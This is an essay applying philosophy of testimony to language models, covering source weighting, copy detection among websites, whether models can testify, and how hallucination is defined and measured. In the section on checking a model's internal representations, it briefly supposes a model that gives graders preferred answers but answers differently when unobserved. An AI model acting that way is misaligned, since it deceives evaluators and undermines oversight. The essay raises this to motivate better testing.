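A model with the right tools can check some claims for itself. It can calculate whether the percentages in a report add up. If a manual says that a sorting function leaves equal items in their original order, the model can test this by running the function. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so the model doesn't have to trust the mathematician, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. A thermometer or a camera can show what is happening now. The model can also find out whether installation instructions work by following them.

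The results of these checks usually reach the model as text, but they are not testimony, because nobody is asserting the calculator's output. Reading it is more like reading a gauge. Searching the web is different, because a second page about the bridge is more testimony, however useful it may be.

Most of what people ask about the world can't be checked this way. No calculation shows when somebody was born, what a minister said in a meeting or how many people died in a flood. A model can't rerun a clinical trial the way it can rerun a program. It can check the published statistics, but it has to take the researchers' word that the patients existed. The subjects beyond these checks include nearly all of history and biography, most news, and people's accounts of their own lives, and these are also where fabrications are hardest to catch.

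Calculation can sometimes help in one of these areas by testing whether reports are consistent. Suppose the website says that the bridge opened on Sunday, 3 May 1934. That date was a Thursday, so at least part of the report is wrong. In 1931, 3 May fell on a Sunday, which suggests that the author had the day right and the year wrong. The calculation itself doesn't rely on testimony, but it is possible only because somebody reported the day of the week. A camera pointed at the bridge would have a similar limit, since any plaque it showed with "1931" on it would be testimony too.

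One could also check a source's claims where possible and, if they hold up, trust the source on other matters. People come to trust a doctor or a friend this way, but the inference can easily go wrong. A developer could calculate sunrise times and find that the ones printed in a newspaper are all correct. The newspaper gets those times from astronomers, though, so their accuracy shows very little about how carefully its reporters look up dates.

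### Weighing the newspaper against the website

Now suppose that somebody has done enough checking to know that the newspaper is right about such dates 90% of the time and the website 60% of the time. Suppose also that 1931 and 1934 are the only possible years and that, before reading either source, both are equally likely. Bayes' rule says how to combine the reports:

odds after the reports = odds before × (probability of the reports if 1931 is right ÷ probability of the reports if 1934 is right).

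The newspaper would report 1931 with probability 0.9 if that were the correct year and 0.1 if it were not, so its report favours 1931 by 9 to 1. The website would report 1934 with probability 0.6 if that were correct and 0.4 if it were not, so its report favours 1934 by 1.5 to 1. Together they give odds of 9 to 1.5 in favour of 1931, or a probability of about 86%.

Suppose the website's text turns up on six sites, including its own. If the model treats them as six independent sources, it raises 1.5 to the sixth power, which gives about 11.4, and 1934 becomes the more likely year. If the other five copied the text without checking it, the model should count all six as one source, and its original answer stands. In an intermediate case, the copiers might independently look up one date in five, and the model could then count each of the five copies as a fifth of a source.

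| Reports counted | Odds of 1931 to 1934 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper alone | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Newspaper and website | 9 : 1.5 | 86% |
| Newspaper and six sites, counted as independent | 9 : 11.4 | 44% |
| Newspaper and six sites, counted as one source | 9 : 1.5 | 86% |
| Newspaper and six sites, each copy counted as a fifth | 9 : 2.25 | 80% |

Copies usually do more harm than in this example, which allows only two possible years. When there are many wrong years to choose from, independent sources seldom give the same one, so their agreement is strong evidence, and mistaking a copy for an independent source is a larger error. With ten equally likely wrong years, counting a single copy as independent lowers the probability of 1931 from 79% to 28%.

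The result also depends on the even starting odds. If engineering records had already made 1934 twenty times as likely as 1931, the probability of 1931 would be only 23% after taking both the newspaper and the website into account. The newspaper's report, like the reports of frost given to the prince, would be outweighed by what was already known.

For reductionists, a model is justified in giving Answer A (1931, from the newspaper) if it has grounds for thinking the newspaper is reliable and gives the year on those grounds. Answer B (1934, from the website) is harder for them to defend than for anti-reductionists, who allowed it if the model had read nothing else. A reductionist could accept 1934 if the model attributed it to the website or stated it with about 60% confidence, but not if it stated the year without qualification. Both groups reject the fabrications (Answers C and D) and the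 unsupported citation in Answer E.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Nobody has measured the accuracy of most websites on the opening years of bridges. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate it from the sources' own agreements and disagreements. They rely on two assumptions that support each other: an accurate source mostly gives correct answers, and an answer is probably correct if accurate sources give it. A simple version works like this:

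1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each question, use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each answer is, given which sources support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

A source with accuracy A multiplies the weight of the answer it supports by nA ÷ (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With ten possible wrong answers, a source with a starting accuracy of 80% therefore multiplies the weight by 40. Each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the answers.

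Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied this idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. The programs made more mistakes than the pages did, and a simple scoring method would count a program's misreading of an accurate page as the page's error. The researchers therefore added a step that estimates whether the page really made the claim. They produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

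The scores measured something quite different from popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of the web by PageRank, which ranks pages by the links to them, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also inspected 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because the sampled facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films can score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi, which doesn't show whether its release dates are right.

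More than a billion pages also had almost no record to judge, because the programs found only one fact on each. The researchers therefore pooled small pages with others from the same website. Coady's worry that too few checks are possible applies here on a much larger scale. Pooling helps, but it assumes that one page on a site is a fair guide to another, which is doubtful for a forum where anyone can post.

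Dong and colleagues got better results when they set the starting accuracies by comparing the sources with Freebase, a large public database of facts, than when they started from agreement alone. The average squared error of the method's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This may overstate the improvement, since Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure the error. Freebase was also compiled from what people had written, so the method satisfies Fricker's standard better than the strict one.

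### When sources copy one another

The algorithm above assumes that sources are independent, but on the web they often aren't. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, which both spread across many sites.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the damage copying can do with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source has all five right. Two others copied from a third, which has three employers wrong, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. Estimating the sources' accuracy makes the results worse. For one of the scientists, two sources correctly say Microsoft Research and three say the University of Wisconsin. With the starting values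 above, the correct answer gets a weight of 40² = 1,600 and the wrong one 40³ = 64,000, which gives the wrong answer a probability of about 98%. After one round, the estimated accuracy of the only fully correct source has fallen from 80% to 41% and that of the copied source has risen to 99%, and further rounds start from these estimates.

Shared mistakes can reveal that one source copied another. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree when they are right but rarely make the same error. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. A shared correct answer is then only 1.2 times as likely if one source copied the other as if the two were independent, while a shared mistake is about 400 times as likely. A few identical errors are enough to expose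 a copier, but only if one knows which answers are errors. Dong and colleagues avoid having to know this in advance by repeatedly estimating the copying, the accuracies and the correct answers in turn.

The researchers tested the method on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting the bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting only for copying between bookstores raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Ignoring copying did more harm in a simulation where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, with accuracy weighting alone doing worse than a majority vote.

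The researchers also simulated groups of sources trying to plant a falsehood among 25 others. Even a thousand sources failed when all but one of them copied everything. But when the source they copied was right about everything else, and they copied it only 80% of the time, four sources were enough to plant one false answer, though planting five false answers took more than 700. A good record therefore protects readers fairly well against sources that are often wrong, but poorly against one that is accurate until it has something to gain.

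These methods are also hard to apply to the whole web. The Google researchers noted that some sites copy data from others, but treated sources as independent because nobody had found a way to detect copying among billions of pages.

Ordinary pretraining makes no such estimates, so a copy raises the probability of the year it gives just as an independent report would. Removing duplicates catches pages that share their wording but usually misses a paraphrase by someone who simply trusted the website. To discount the paraphrase, a developer would have to compare the mistakes that different sites make, which is possible only if the training data still records which site each page came from.

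## Views on which the speaker matters as well as the hearer

A reader can have excellent reasons to trust a bad source. If she also has no reason to doubt it, reductionists and anti-reductionists can both allow her to believe what it says, because both focus mainly on the hearer. Other philosophers also require something of the speaker. Some say the speaker must be reliable, others that they must know what they are talking about, and others that they must take responsibility for what they say.

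### Reasons in the hearer and reliability in the speaker

Jennifer Lackey, who used the alien notebook to argue against the presumptive right, also rejects reductionism. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006), she proposed a hybrid view in which the hearer needs some positive reasons to trust the report, and the report must in fact be reliable, meaning roughly that it comes from a speaker whose statements of that kind are likely to be true. The hearer's reasons can be weaker than reductionists require because they don't have to provide all the justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need only make it "not irrational" to rely on the speaker.

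Lackey gives examples of such reasons in an interview with Richard Marshall, *on testimony*. Some concern the setting: people are less critical of an astronomy lecture than of an astrology lecture. Some concern the subject, since people are more dependable about what they had for dinner than about their children's achievements. Others concern the kind of speaker, such as an accountant talking about taxes or a politician talking about an opponent during a campaign. A language model could learn generalisations like these from text. But Lackey, like the strict reductionists, wants reasons that do not rest on testimony, so the model would still need tools to check at least a few things itself.

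Lackey argues for the second requirement with a case in which the hearer has excellent reasons. Fred knows that Helen is highly reliable, and she tells him that her friend is an expert on wild birds. The friend tells Fred that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. This is true, but Helen was wrong about her friend, who knows very little about birds and believes the claim out of wishful thinking. Lackey concludes that Fred's belief is not justified, because his source was unreliable, even though he had good reasons to trust it.

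Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, objects that nobody would ordinarily call Fred unjustified, since anyone who wasn't an expert on birds would have trusted the friend on Helen's recommendation. Faulkner (2009), also reviewing the book, objects that Lackey's view is not really a hybrid. Faulkner thinks it amounts to the claim that a hearer's reasons justify a belief only if they lead her to reliable testimony, which a reductionist could also accept.

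Neither objection matters much to a developer, who cares more about whether users get the right date than about whether the model is blameless. A model could easily end up in Fred's position if, for example, a good encyclopedia recommends a website that has since changed hands. In the bridge example, suppose the website looks like a careful reference work. A reductionist who considered only the model's reasons might accept Answer B (1934, from the website). Lackey would reject it because the site is right about such dates only 60% of the time. The model can't tell this from the site's appearance, so somebody has to measure the site's accuracy.

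### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's second requirement applies to what the speaker says, whether or not she believes it. Many philosophers had instead assumed the transmission view, on which a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it herself. Lackey compares this view to a line of people passing buckets of water, where nobody can pass on a bucket she doesn't have.

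Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a teacher and devout creationist who does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. But Stella studies the textbooks carefully and tells her pupils that they did. The pupils believe her and now seem to know it. If so, they learned it from someone who neither knows nor believes it. She concludes that we learn from people's words rather than from their knowledge.

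Faulkner replies that the example shows only that the transmission view needs rewording. Stella may not know that humans evolved, but biologists do, and her lesson connects the pupils with them. Knowledge could therefore pass through a speaker who lacks it, as long as somebody earlier in the chain has it. This version of the view suits language models well, since a model without beliefs could still pass on what a reporter knew. But it also makes it essential where an answer came from. Answer A (1931, from the newspaper) would pass on knowledge if the reporter had looked up the date. Answer D (1931, guessed) would not, because it doesn't come from anyone who knew the date.

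A harder case for Faulkner would be one in which Stella combines facts from two textbooks and tells her pupils a conclusion that nobody has drawn before. Models do this when they take the date a bridge was built from one page and the date it came down from another, and calculate how long it stood. In both cases, earlier people knew the separate facts, but none of them knew the conclusion.

Faulkner could treat this case as he treats another of Lackey's examples, a woman called Bertha. Because of a brain lesion, Bertha mistakes each kind of animal for another in a regular pattern. Surgery then altered her speech so that it exactly reverses the pattern. She might see a horse, believe it is a cow, and say "horse". Her beliefs are wrong and she means to say something she thinks is false, but her words are reliable. Faulkner agrees that we could learn about animals from Bertha, but only as we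 learn about the temperature from a thermometer. He denies that this is testimony, because in the central cases of testimony people tell us what they believe.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a hearer's belief rests on the same evidence as the speaker's. This inheritance view runs into trouble when two speakers agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose one detective has strong evidence that Steph alone stole a curry, and another has strong evidence that Seth alone did. Both tell you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, but the evidence you would inherit points to two different people. Similarly, the newspaper and the website both support the answer yes if someone asks whether the bridge was open by 1935, though they disagree about the year.

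Zimmerman accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her, but he doesn't think this shows that words matter more than beliefs. If the pupils found out that she rejected what she taught, and why, some of them might reject it too, which suggests they had been relying on an assumption about her beliefs. He also thinks speakers like Stella are rare. People more often form their beliefs carefully and then say whatever suits them, so liars and flatterers greatly outnumber those who say true things they don't believe. A sensible listener will therefore usually want to know what the speaker thinks.

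### Checking what a model says or what it represents

This dispute affects what developers should test. If testimony transmits knowledge through the speaker's beliefs, developers should check whether a model that answers "1931" also represents 1931 internally as the correct year. They could, for example, train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which statements it treats as true, then compare its predictions with the model's answers. If only statements matter, developers can ignore the internal activity and measure how often the answers are right.

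Checking a model's beliefs makes sense only if it has some. *Are language models rational?* (2024) allows that a model may have none after pretraining alone, but argues that later training could change this. If developers selected the training text for being true, one could argue that the model's internal states have the function of being truthful and therefore count as beliefs. Text that was mostly true by chance would not be enough. Oddly, this would mean that if two developers chose exactly the same text, one because it was true and the other because it was well written, only the first developer's model would have beliefs. The two models could have identical parameters, so inspecting the parameters would not reveal the difference.

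*The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, argues that one can judge a model's outputs without attributing mental states to it. If a model outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data, the assertion is unjustified, whatever is happening inside the model. This approach avoids the question of belief, but the grader still has to find out whether the model had the tracking data.

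Measuring answers can also miss what a speaker says elsewhere, as Stella's case shows. She is reliable in the classroom because she keeps her religion out of her lessons, so someone who graded only the lessons would not learn what she says about evolution at church. A model that learned to give the answers its graders prefer might likewise answer differently when nobody is grading. Tests of its answers can reveal this only if they include the situations in which people will use it. An internal check might give an earlier warning, but the classifier may itself be wrong, so a mismatch between a model's answer and what the model seems to represent internally is better treated as a reason to test further than as an error.

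### Justification by a dependable process

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Testimony involves two processes, the speaker's way of arriving at statements and the hearer's way of deciding which statements to accept.

This is easy to apply to a model that cannot explain why it relies on a page. Suppose the newspaper is right about opening years 90% of the time, and the model reproduces the newspaper's dates correctly 95% of the time. If we ignore the rare cases in which a copying error corrects a mistake, 85.5% of the dates it takes from the newspaper will be right. For dates from the website, the figure is 57%. Answer D gets no credit for being correct, because a model that guesses opening years will usually be wrong.

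Reliabilists disagree about whether the speaker's process should count when assessing the hearer's belief. Sanford Goldberg gives the example of Wilma, whose old and dependable friend tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version, the friend knows this. In the other, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma's thinking is the same in both versions, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first. A user who has always got correct dates from a model is in the same position as Wilma in the second version when the model invents a date that happens to be right.

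Counting the speaker's process can also seem unfair. Suppose Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no way of knowing this. If the speaker's reliability counts, you may be justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. The difference would look arbitrary to you, but not to somebody who had records of both speakers' accuracy, as a developer might have for two websites.

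A more serious difficulty for developers is deciding what counts as the process. Suppose a model gives the correct opening year for 97% of questions about famous bridges and 55% of questions about obscure ones, and nine out of ten questions concern famous bridges. Overall, about 93% of its answers are correct. If someone asks about an obscure bridge, the process could be "answering questions about bridges", which is very reliable, or "answering questions about obscure bridges", which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The same ambiguity arises if a developer uses calibration as a substitute for tracking sources, since a model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about obscure bridges.

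*Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes describing the process by what the system can consult and how it checks its answers. A system that retrieves medical guidelines may answer many medical questions correctly without being reliable about medicine in general. It may be reliable only about what the guidelines contain, and have no means of finding out a particular patient's blood pressure. Describing the process as answering from guidelines makes this limit clear before anyone relies on the system for a question the guidelines can't answer. The proposal does not remove every ambiguity, since a model that retrieves documents might still be much better with some kinds of document than with others.

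### Taking responsibility for a statement

Defenders of the assurance view think reliability leaves out what is distinctive about being told something. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. I might believe a letter because I recognise the handwriting of someone who is always right, but if she tells me something, she also offers me her word. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes this as an invitation. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to believe, and intends the hearer to get it by recognising that intention.

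On this view, the speaker's assurance is not evidence. My fingerprint in a shop is evidence that I was there whether or not I meant to leave it, but I can't assure you of something by accident. Benjamin McMyler emphasises that an assurance entitles the hearer to refer challenges back to the speaker. If someone challenges the traveller's belief that her hotel is to the left, she can answer that the stranger told her so, and the stranger then has to defend it. Moran's version allows that an assurance may give the hearer a reason without giving her a good one. Whether the reason is good depends on things such as whether the speaker knows what he is talking about.

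Lackey's main objection involves an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Your friend has assured only you, but your belief seems no better justified than Evelyn's.

Another objection is that Hinchman's account demands too much of hearers. To recognise an invitation to trust, a hearer has to think about what the speaker intends her to think about the speaker's intentions. Developmental studies suggest that children cannot do this until they are about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

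A model in training is more like Evelyn than like you, because most authors wrote for human readers, and pretraining includes private arguments on forums as well as articles addressed to the public. If Evelyn is no worse off for eavesdropping, neither is the model for lacking an assurance. Assurances may still matter indirectly, because a newspaper that would have to print a correction has a reason to check its dates first. But then the newspaper's willingness to answer for its statements is ordinary evidence of their reliability, which a reductionist could also use.

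### Whether a model is a party to testimony

If testimony requires someone to take responsibility, a language model may be unable to give it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the widely held view that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. They argue that this also limits when a machine's output can be a reason for belief, so a gap in responsibility creates a gap in testimony. They suggest that we will have to live with this gap in testimony unless we give up technological society.

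*AI assertion* holds that a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model straight out of pretraining fails the first condition, because it only continues text. Further training to stay close to its sources might give its outputs a descriptive function. The second condition is harder to meet, because it is not obvious that lowering a model's reward is a sanction in the way that losing one's reputation is.

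Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by an argument about respect. A cooperative speaker respects the listener by taking her purpose into account and trying to get things right for her. In a shared activity, this kind of respect calls for respect in return. Almotahari thinks we do not owe such respect to present models. He infers that they do not have it for us, and so cannot tell us things as people do. Someone who thinks that models do take account of a user's purpose could use the same reasoning to conclude that we owe them respect.

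Almotahari also reports a reply from philosophers who think machines can make assertions. When a recorded voice announces a flight at an airport, passengers learn the gate number just as they would from an employee, so it is hard to see why only the employee's announcement would be an assertion. Almotahari allows that people can gain knowledge from models, but suggests that a model may be more like a reliable clock than like a person who tells you the time. The example is also complicated because the airline is responsible for the announcement whether a person or a machine makes it.

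Ted Mark, in an abstract in UC Irvine's *Epistemology Booklet* (2026), treats models as systems that could report what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. On this reading, "1931" might mean that a well-informed local historian would say 1931. The answer's value would then depend on which speaker the model was imitating, which users rarely know. Ori Freiman has proposed putting model output in a separate category, "quasi-testimony", but *How is "AI testimony" possible?* rejects the category as unnecessary.

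Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that revising the definition of testimony does little to settle practical questions. He assumes that current models have no mental states and so are not literally testifiers, but recommends treating them as if they were when the comparison helps. For example, someone deciding which of two models to trust can use what philosophers have written about choosing between human experts. Anyone making the comparison has to check it each time, because a model differs from a human expert in ways that may matter to the question.

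These arguments mostly concern a model as a speaker, but a model may not be a hearer either, since nobody tells it anything during pretraining. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a model trained on text does not take part in the exchange the way a normal hearer does, by trusting a speaker under shared norms.

Even if this is right, the theories of testimony still apply to the developers who choose the training text, because they are hearers and can have reasons to trust one source over another. Different parties could therefore meet Lackey's two requirements. The developers would need modest reasons for including a newspaper, and the newspaper would need to be reliable. The model itself is more like a hearer when it uses retrieved pages, because it has the page in its context when it answers and can take the author and date into account.

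### Text that nobody answers for

Although *Grounding Without Corrective Control* denies that models inherit testimonial standing, it allows that their training text may still support what they say. Whether it does depends on whether people corrected the text against the facts and whether the effects of those corrections survived data selection and training. It isn't enough that people wrote the text, because a large body of propaganda can shape a model as strongly as a large body of measurements, even though its writers revised it to please an audience or a party.

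Developers could test part of this condition by asking the model about claims that newspapers had later corrected. If it usually gave the original version, its answers would not reflect corrections that are in the archive. The model is quite likely to repeat the original version of stories that many sites copied before the correction appeared.

Training can also add corrections of its own. When a developer rewards a model for code that passes tests or for proofs that a checker accepts, the reward depends on the tests or the checker rather than on a reader's approval. But it covers only what they check, and it stops when training stops. If someone discovers a new error afterwards, the correction can reach the model only through a live source such as retrieval or the user. A user's correction may last for just one conversation unless the system saves it.

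Machine-written text makes the condition harder to meet. On the assurance view, a page offers no assurance if no person wrote it or read it before publication. On the original transmission view, the page's immediate source has no knowledge to pass on, though Faulkner's version would allow that source to pass on what a human author knew.

Reliabilists need not object to such text, and neither need anyone who agrees with Lackey that words matter more than beliefs. They care about how accurate the text is, which depends on the process that produced it. Suppose 90% of the dates in the newspaper's articles are correct. If a model rewrites the articles and gets 2% of the correct dates wrong, and other models then rewrite the results in the same way, only about 74% of the dates will be correct after ten rounds. But a program that checked each date against official records before writing could produce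 text more accurate than the newspaper's.

Defenders of the assurance view could reply that an organisation can take responsibility for text that no individual wrote or believed. In 2002, the United Nations Population Commission published a report on population trends. In the philosophers' version, each member knew only part of the data, so no member believed the combined findings before reading the report. The report still seems to be the Commission's testimony. A publisher could similarly stand behind a machine-written reference work. But the publisher's assurance is worth something only if it checks the text and corrects mistakes that readers find, and a spammer who posts thousands of unread pages does neither.

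A developer who generates training text is better placed than the spammer to do this, but has to keep records linking the text to its sources. Suppose a newspaper gives the bridge's opening year as 1934 and corrects it to 1931 a week later. If the developer has already turned the first version into a question and answer, the answer will still be 1934. The newspaper cannot correct that answer, and the developer will know to correct it only if the records still link it to the article.

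## Whether a hallucination is a false claim, an unsupported claim or an unjustified one

A model that learned 1934 from the newspaper's first version of the story, and never saw the correction, will give a wrong year that it did not invent. Some researchers would call this a hallucination and others would not, and the definition a developer adopts affects which errors they train against. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

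### Consistency with what the model has read

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with a model's training data or the user's input. It calls an output an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or adds something the input does not support. The paper treats factuality, which is correctness according to an outside authority, as a separate matter.

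Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user later asks about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo, in 2021" is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with everything in the training text. A description of the novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is an extrinsic hallucination. Now suppose the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is right about the Games but is an intrinsic hallucination.

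That last verdict is less strange than it looks, because the user asked what the document says, and "Paris" is a false answer to that question. If she had asked where the Games took place, "Paris" would have been a good answer, and a model that knew about the Games would have had a defeater for the document. Even then, the definition seems to count "Paris" as a hallucination, because it contradicts the input.

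Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Training a model to abstain reduces fabrication but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it better documents can correct its factual errors. Their definition also doesn't require settling what is true, since the standard is the model's own training data.

But the definition tolerates a lot of error, because Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if "any part of the training data" supports it. The supporting page needs no record of accuracy, and a page that contradicts it does not cancel the support. This is more lenient than anti-reductionism, which would treat the contradicting page as a defeater. If the training data held both the newspaper's original story and its correction, the answer "1934" would not count as a hallucination. A developer could even lower a model's hallucination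 rate by adding a page to the training data that dates the bridge to 1929, because the invented year would then have support. The developer would need a separate factuality test to catch the error.

The definition is also hard to apply, because few companies publish their training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write some of their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most models have read, and others about things that do not exist. If a model gave a date from another page in its training data that differed from Wikipedia's, it would presumably fail the test, although its answer would not be a hallucination under the definition. The Wikipedia questions therefore work much like a factuality test with Wikipedia as the reference.

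### Falsity in a chosen reference world

Suppose a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it departs from the passage, but someone who studies general question answering probably wouldn't. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) think such disagreements arise because researchers don't state their standard of truth, and they want every evaluation to specify three things.

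The first is a reference world, which determines what is true for the task. It might be a document, a database or the position in a game of chess. The second is a view function, which selects the part of that world available to the model for a given question. It might select a whole article, a few search results, or nothing if the model must answer from memory. The third is a conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree. For example, retrieved documents might override what the model learned in training.

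With these in place, a truth function T labels each claim c in the response to an input x as true, false or unknown. The response hallucinates if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c.

An unknown claim does not count as a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a page saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. It made up both claims, but only the one about the capital is classed as false. The population claim is unknown because no document mentions it.

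The conflict policy reflects a view about testimony. Chess is a convenient setting for HalluWorld, the benchmark that accompanies the definition, because the board settles every claim. But most of us know when a bridge opened only from reports. Suppose the reference world contains the newspaper, which gives the year as 1931, and the website, which gives 1934. An anti-reductionist policy might label a reported claim true unless another source contradicts it. Here the sources contradict each other, so the policy would label both years unknown, and a model could give either without hallucinating.

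A reductionist policy would weigh the sources by how accurate they have been. With the accuracies used earlier, 1931 has a probability of about 86% and 1934 about 14%. If the policy labels claims true above 80% and false below 20%, then "1934" is a hallucination. With limits of 90% and 10%, both years are unknown again, even though the model's answer is the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree, but point out that evaluators already choose one without saying so.

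Their definition also hides the case on which the philosophers most clearly disagree. If a single page by an unknown author gives the bridge's opening year, an anti-reductionist evaluator would label the year true and a reductionist one would label it unknown. The definition counts neither label as a hallucination, so both evaluators would report the same hallucination rate. Readers would see the difference only if the evaluators also published the number of unknown claims.

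Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from an inaccurate picture of the world, not those of a model that is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. The formula also doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error, because it is applied only to the claims in the response.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define hallucinations more narrowly, as errors that a model states without appropriate qualification, and Kim and colleagues take a similar view. Under this definition, "It may have opened in 1934, but I'm not sure" would be an error but not a hallucination. If the model is actually confident that the date is 1934, Yona and colleagues call its error an "honest mistake", which only better knowledge can correct.

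### Wrong answers and wrong citations

Lawyers need to know whether a statement is correct and which authority supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) therefore assesses legal research tools on both. Suppose a tool correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call a correct but ungrounded answer incomplete, because it makes no false statement about a source.

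In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The best, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, gave a correct and grounded answer to 65% of the questions. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which would be accurate if a hallucination were only a citation to a document that does not exist. But Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

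In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI relied on the legal standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled, and linked to a real case that described *Casey*. The answer followed its source, so it might not count as a hallucination under a definition based only on consistency with the input. Under the legal definition it is a hallucination because the law had changed. The tool inherited the error from its source and missed a defeater, the later ruling.

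Magesh and colleagues also consider whether the sources are appropriate when they call an answer "grounded". The answer must rest on law that governs the question, so a citation to a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded even if the answer describes the case accurately. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the retrieved documents, whether or not those documents are trustworthy.

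### Tracing false claims to the training data

How many of a model's false claims have a source? Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, tried to find out. They define a hallucination as a stated fact that conflicts with established knowledge or with the context the user provides. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine kinds of task, split them into separate claims and checked the claims automatically. They then searched training collections for a sample of the false ones and sorted these into three types:

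- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
- Type C: neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was there.

The results varied widely between tasks. When models wrote programs, they sometimes imported software packages that do not exist. Olmo, whose developers publish its training data, invented 73 different package names, and 28 of them (38%) appeared in that data. For the other seven models, the researchers had to search public collections as stand-ins for the training data, and found between 42% and 72% of the invented names. The 72% figure is based on only 29 names.

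These are Type B errors, but few of them look like false testimony. One file in a project may import another by name, which works in that project but fails anywhere else. Other names belonged to discontinued packages or to parts of larger ones, and some, such as "my_class" and "your_module", look like placeholders. The text that the model learned from was often correct in its original context, so a Type B error can occur when the model repeats a true statement outside the context that made it true, and not only when it repeats a false one.

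Models that gave the wrong college for a US senator mostly made Type A errors. For the Llama models, the stand-in collection commonly included a Wikipedia article with the right college. The researchers also asked about famous meetings between people who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models. They counted an error as Type B if any document even mentioned both people, but they seldom found one, so these meetings were almost certainly fabrications.

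The researchers examined 100 false or unsupported statements in summaries by the better models. In 83% of cases the model misread the text it was given, and in the other 17% it added something from outside the text. Of 49 terms that models wrongly introduced when simplifying texts, 65% appeared somewhere in the pretraining data. This shows only that the models had probably seen those terms, since a document can contain a term without supporting the claim in which a model uses it.

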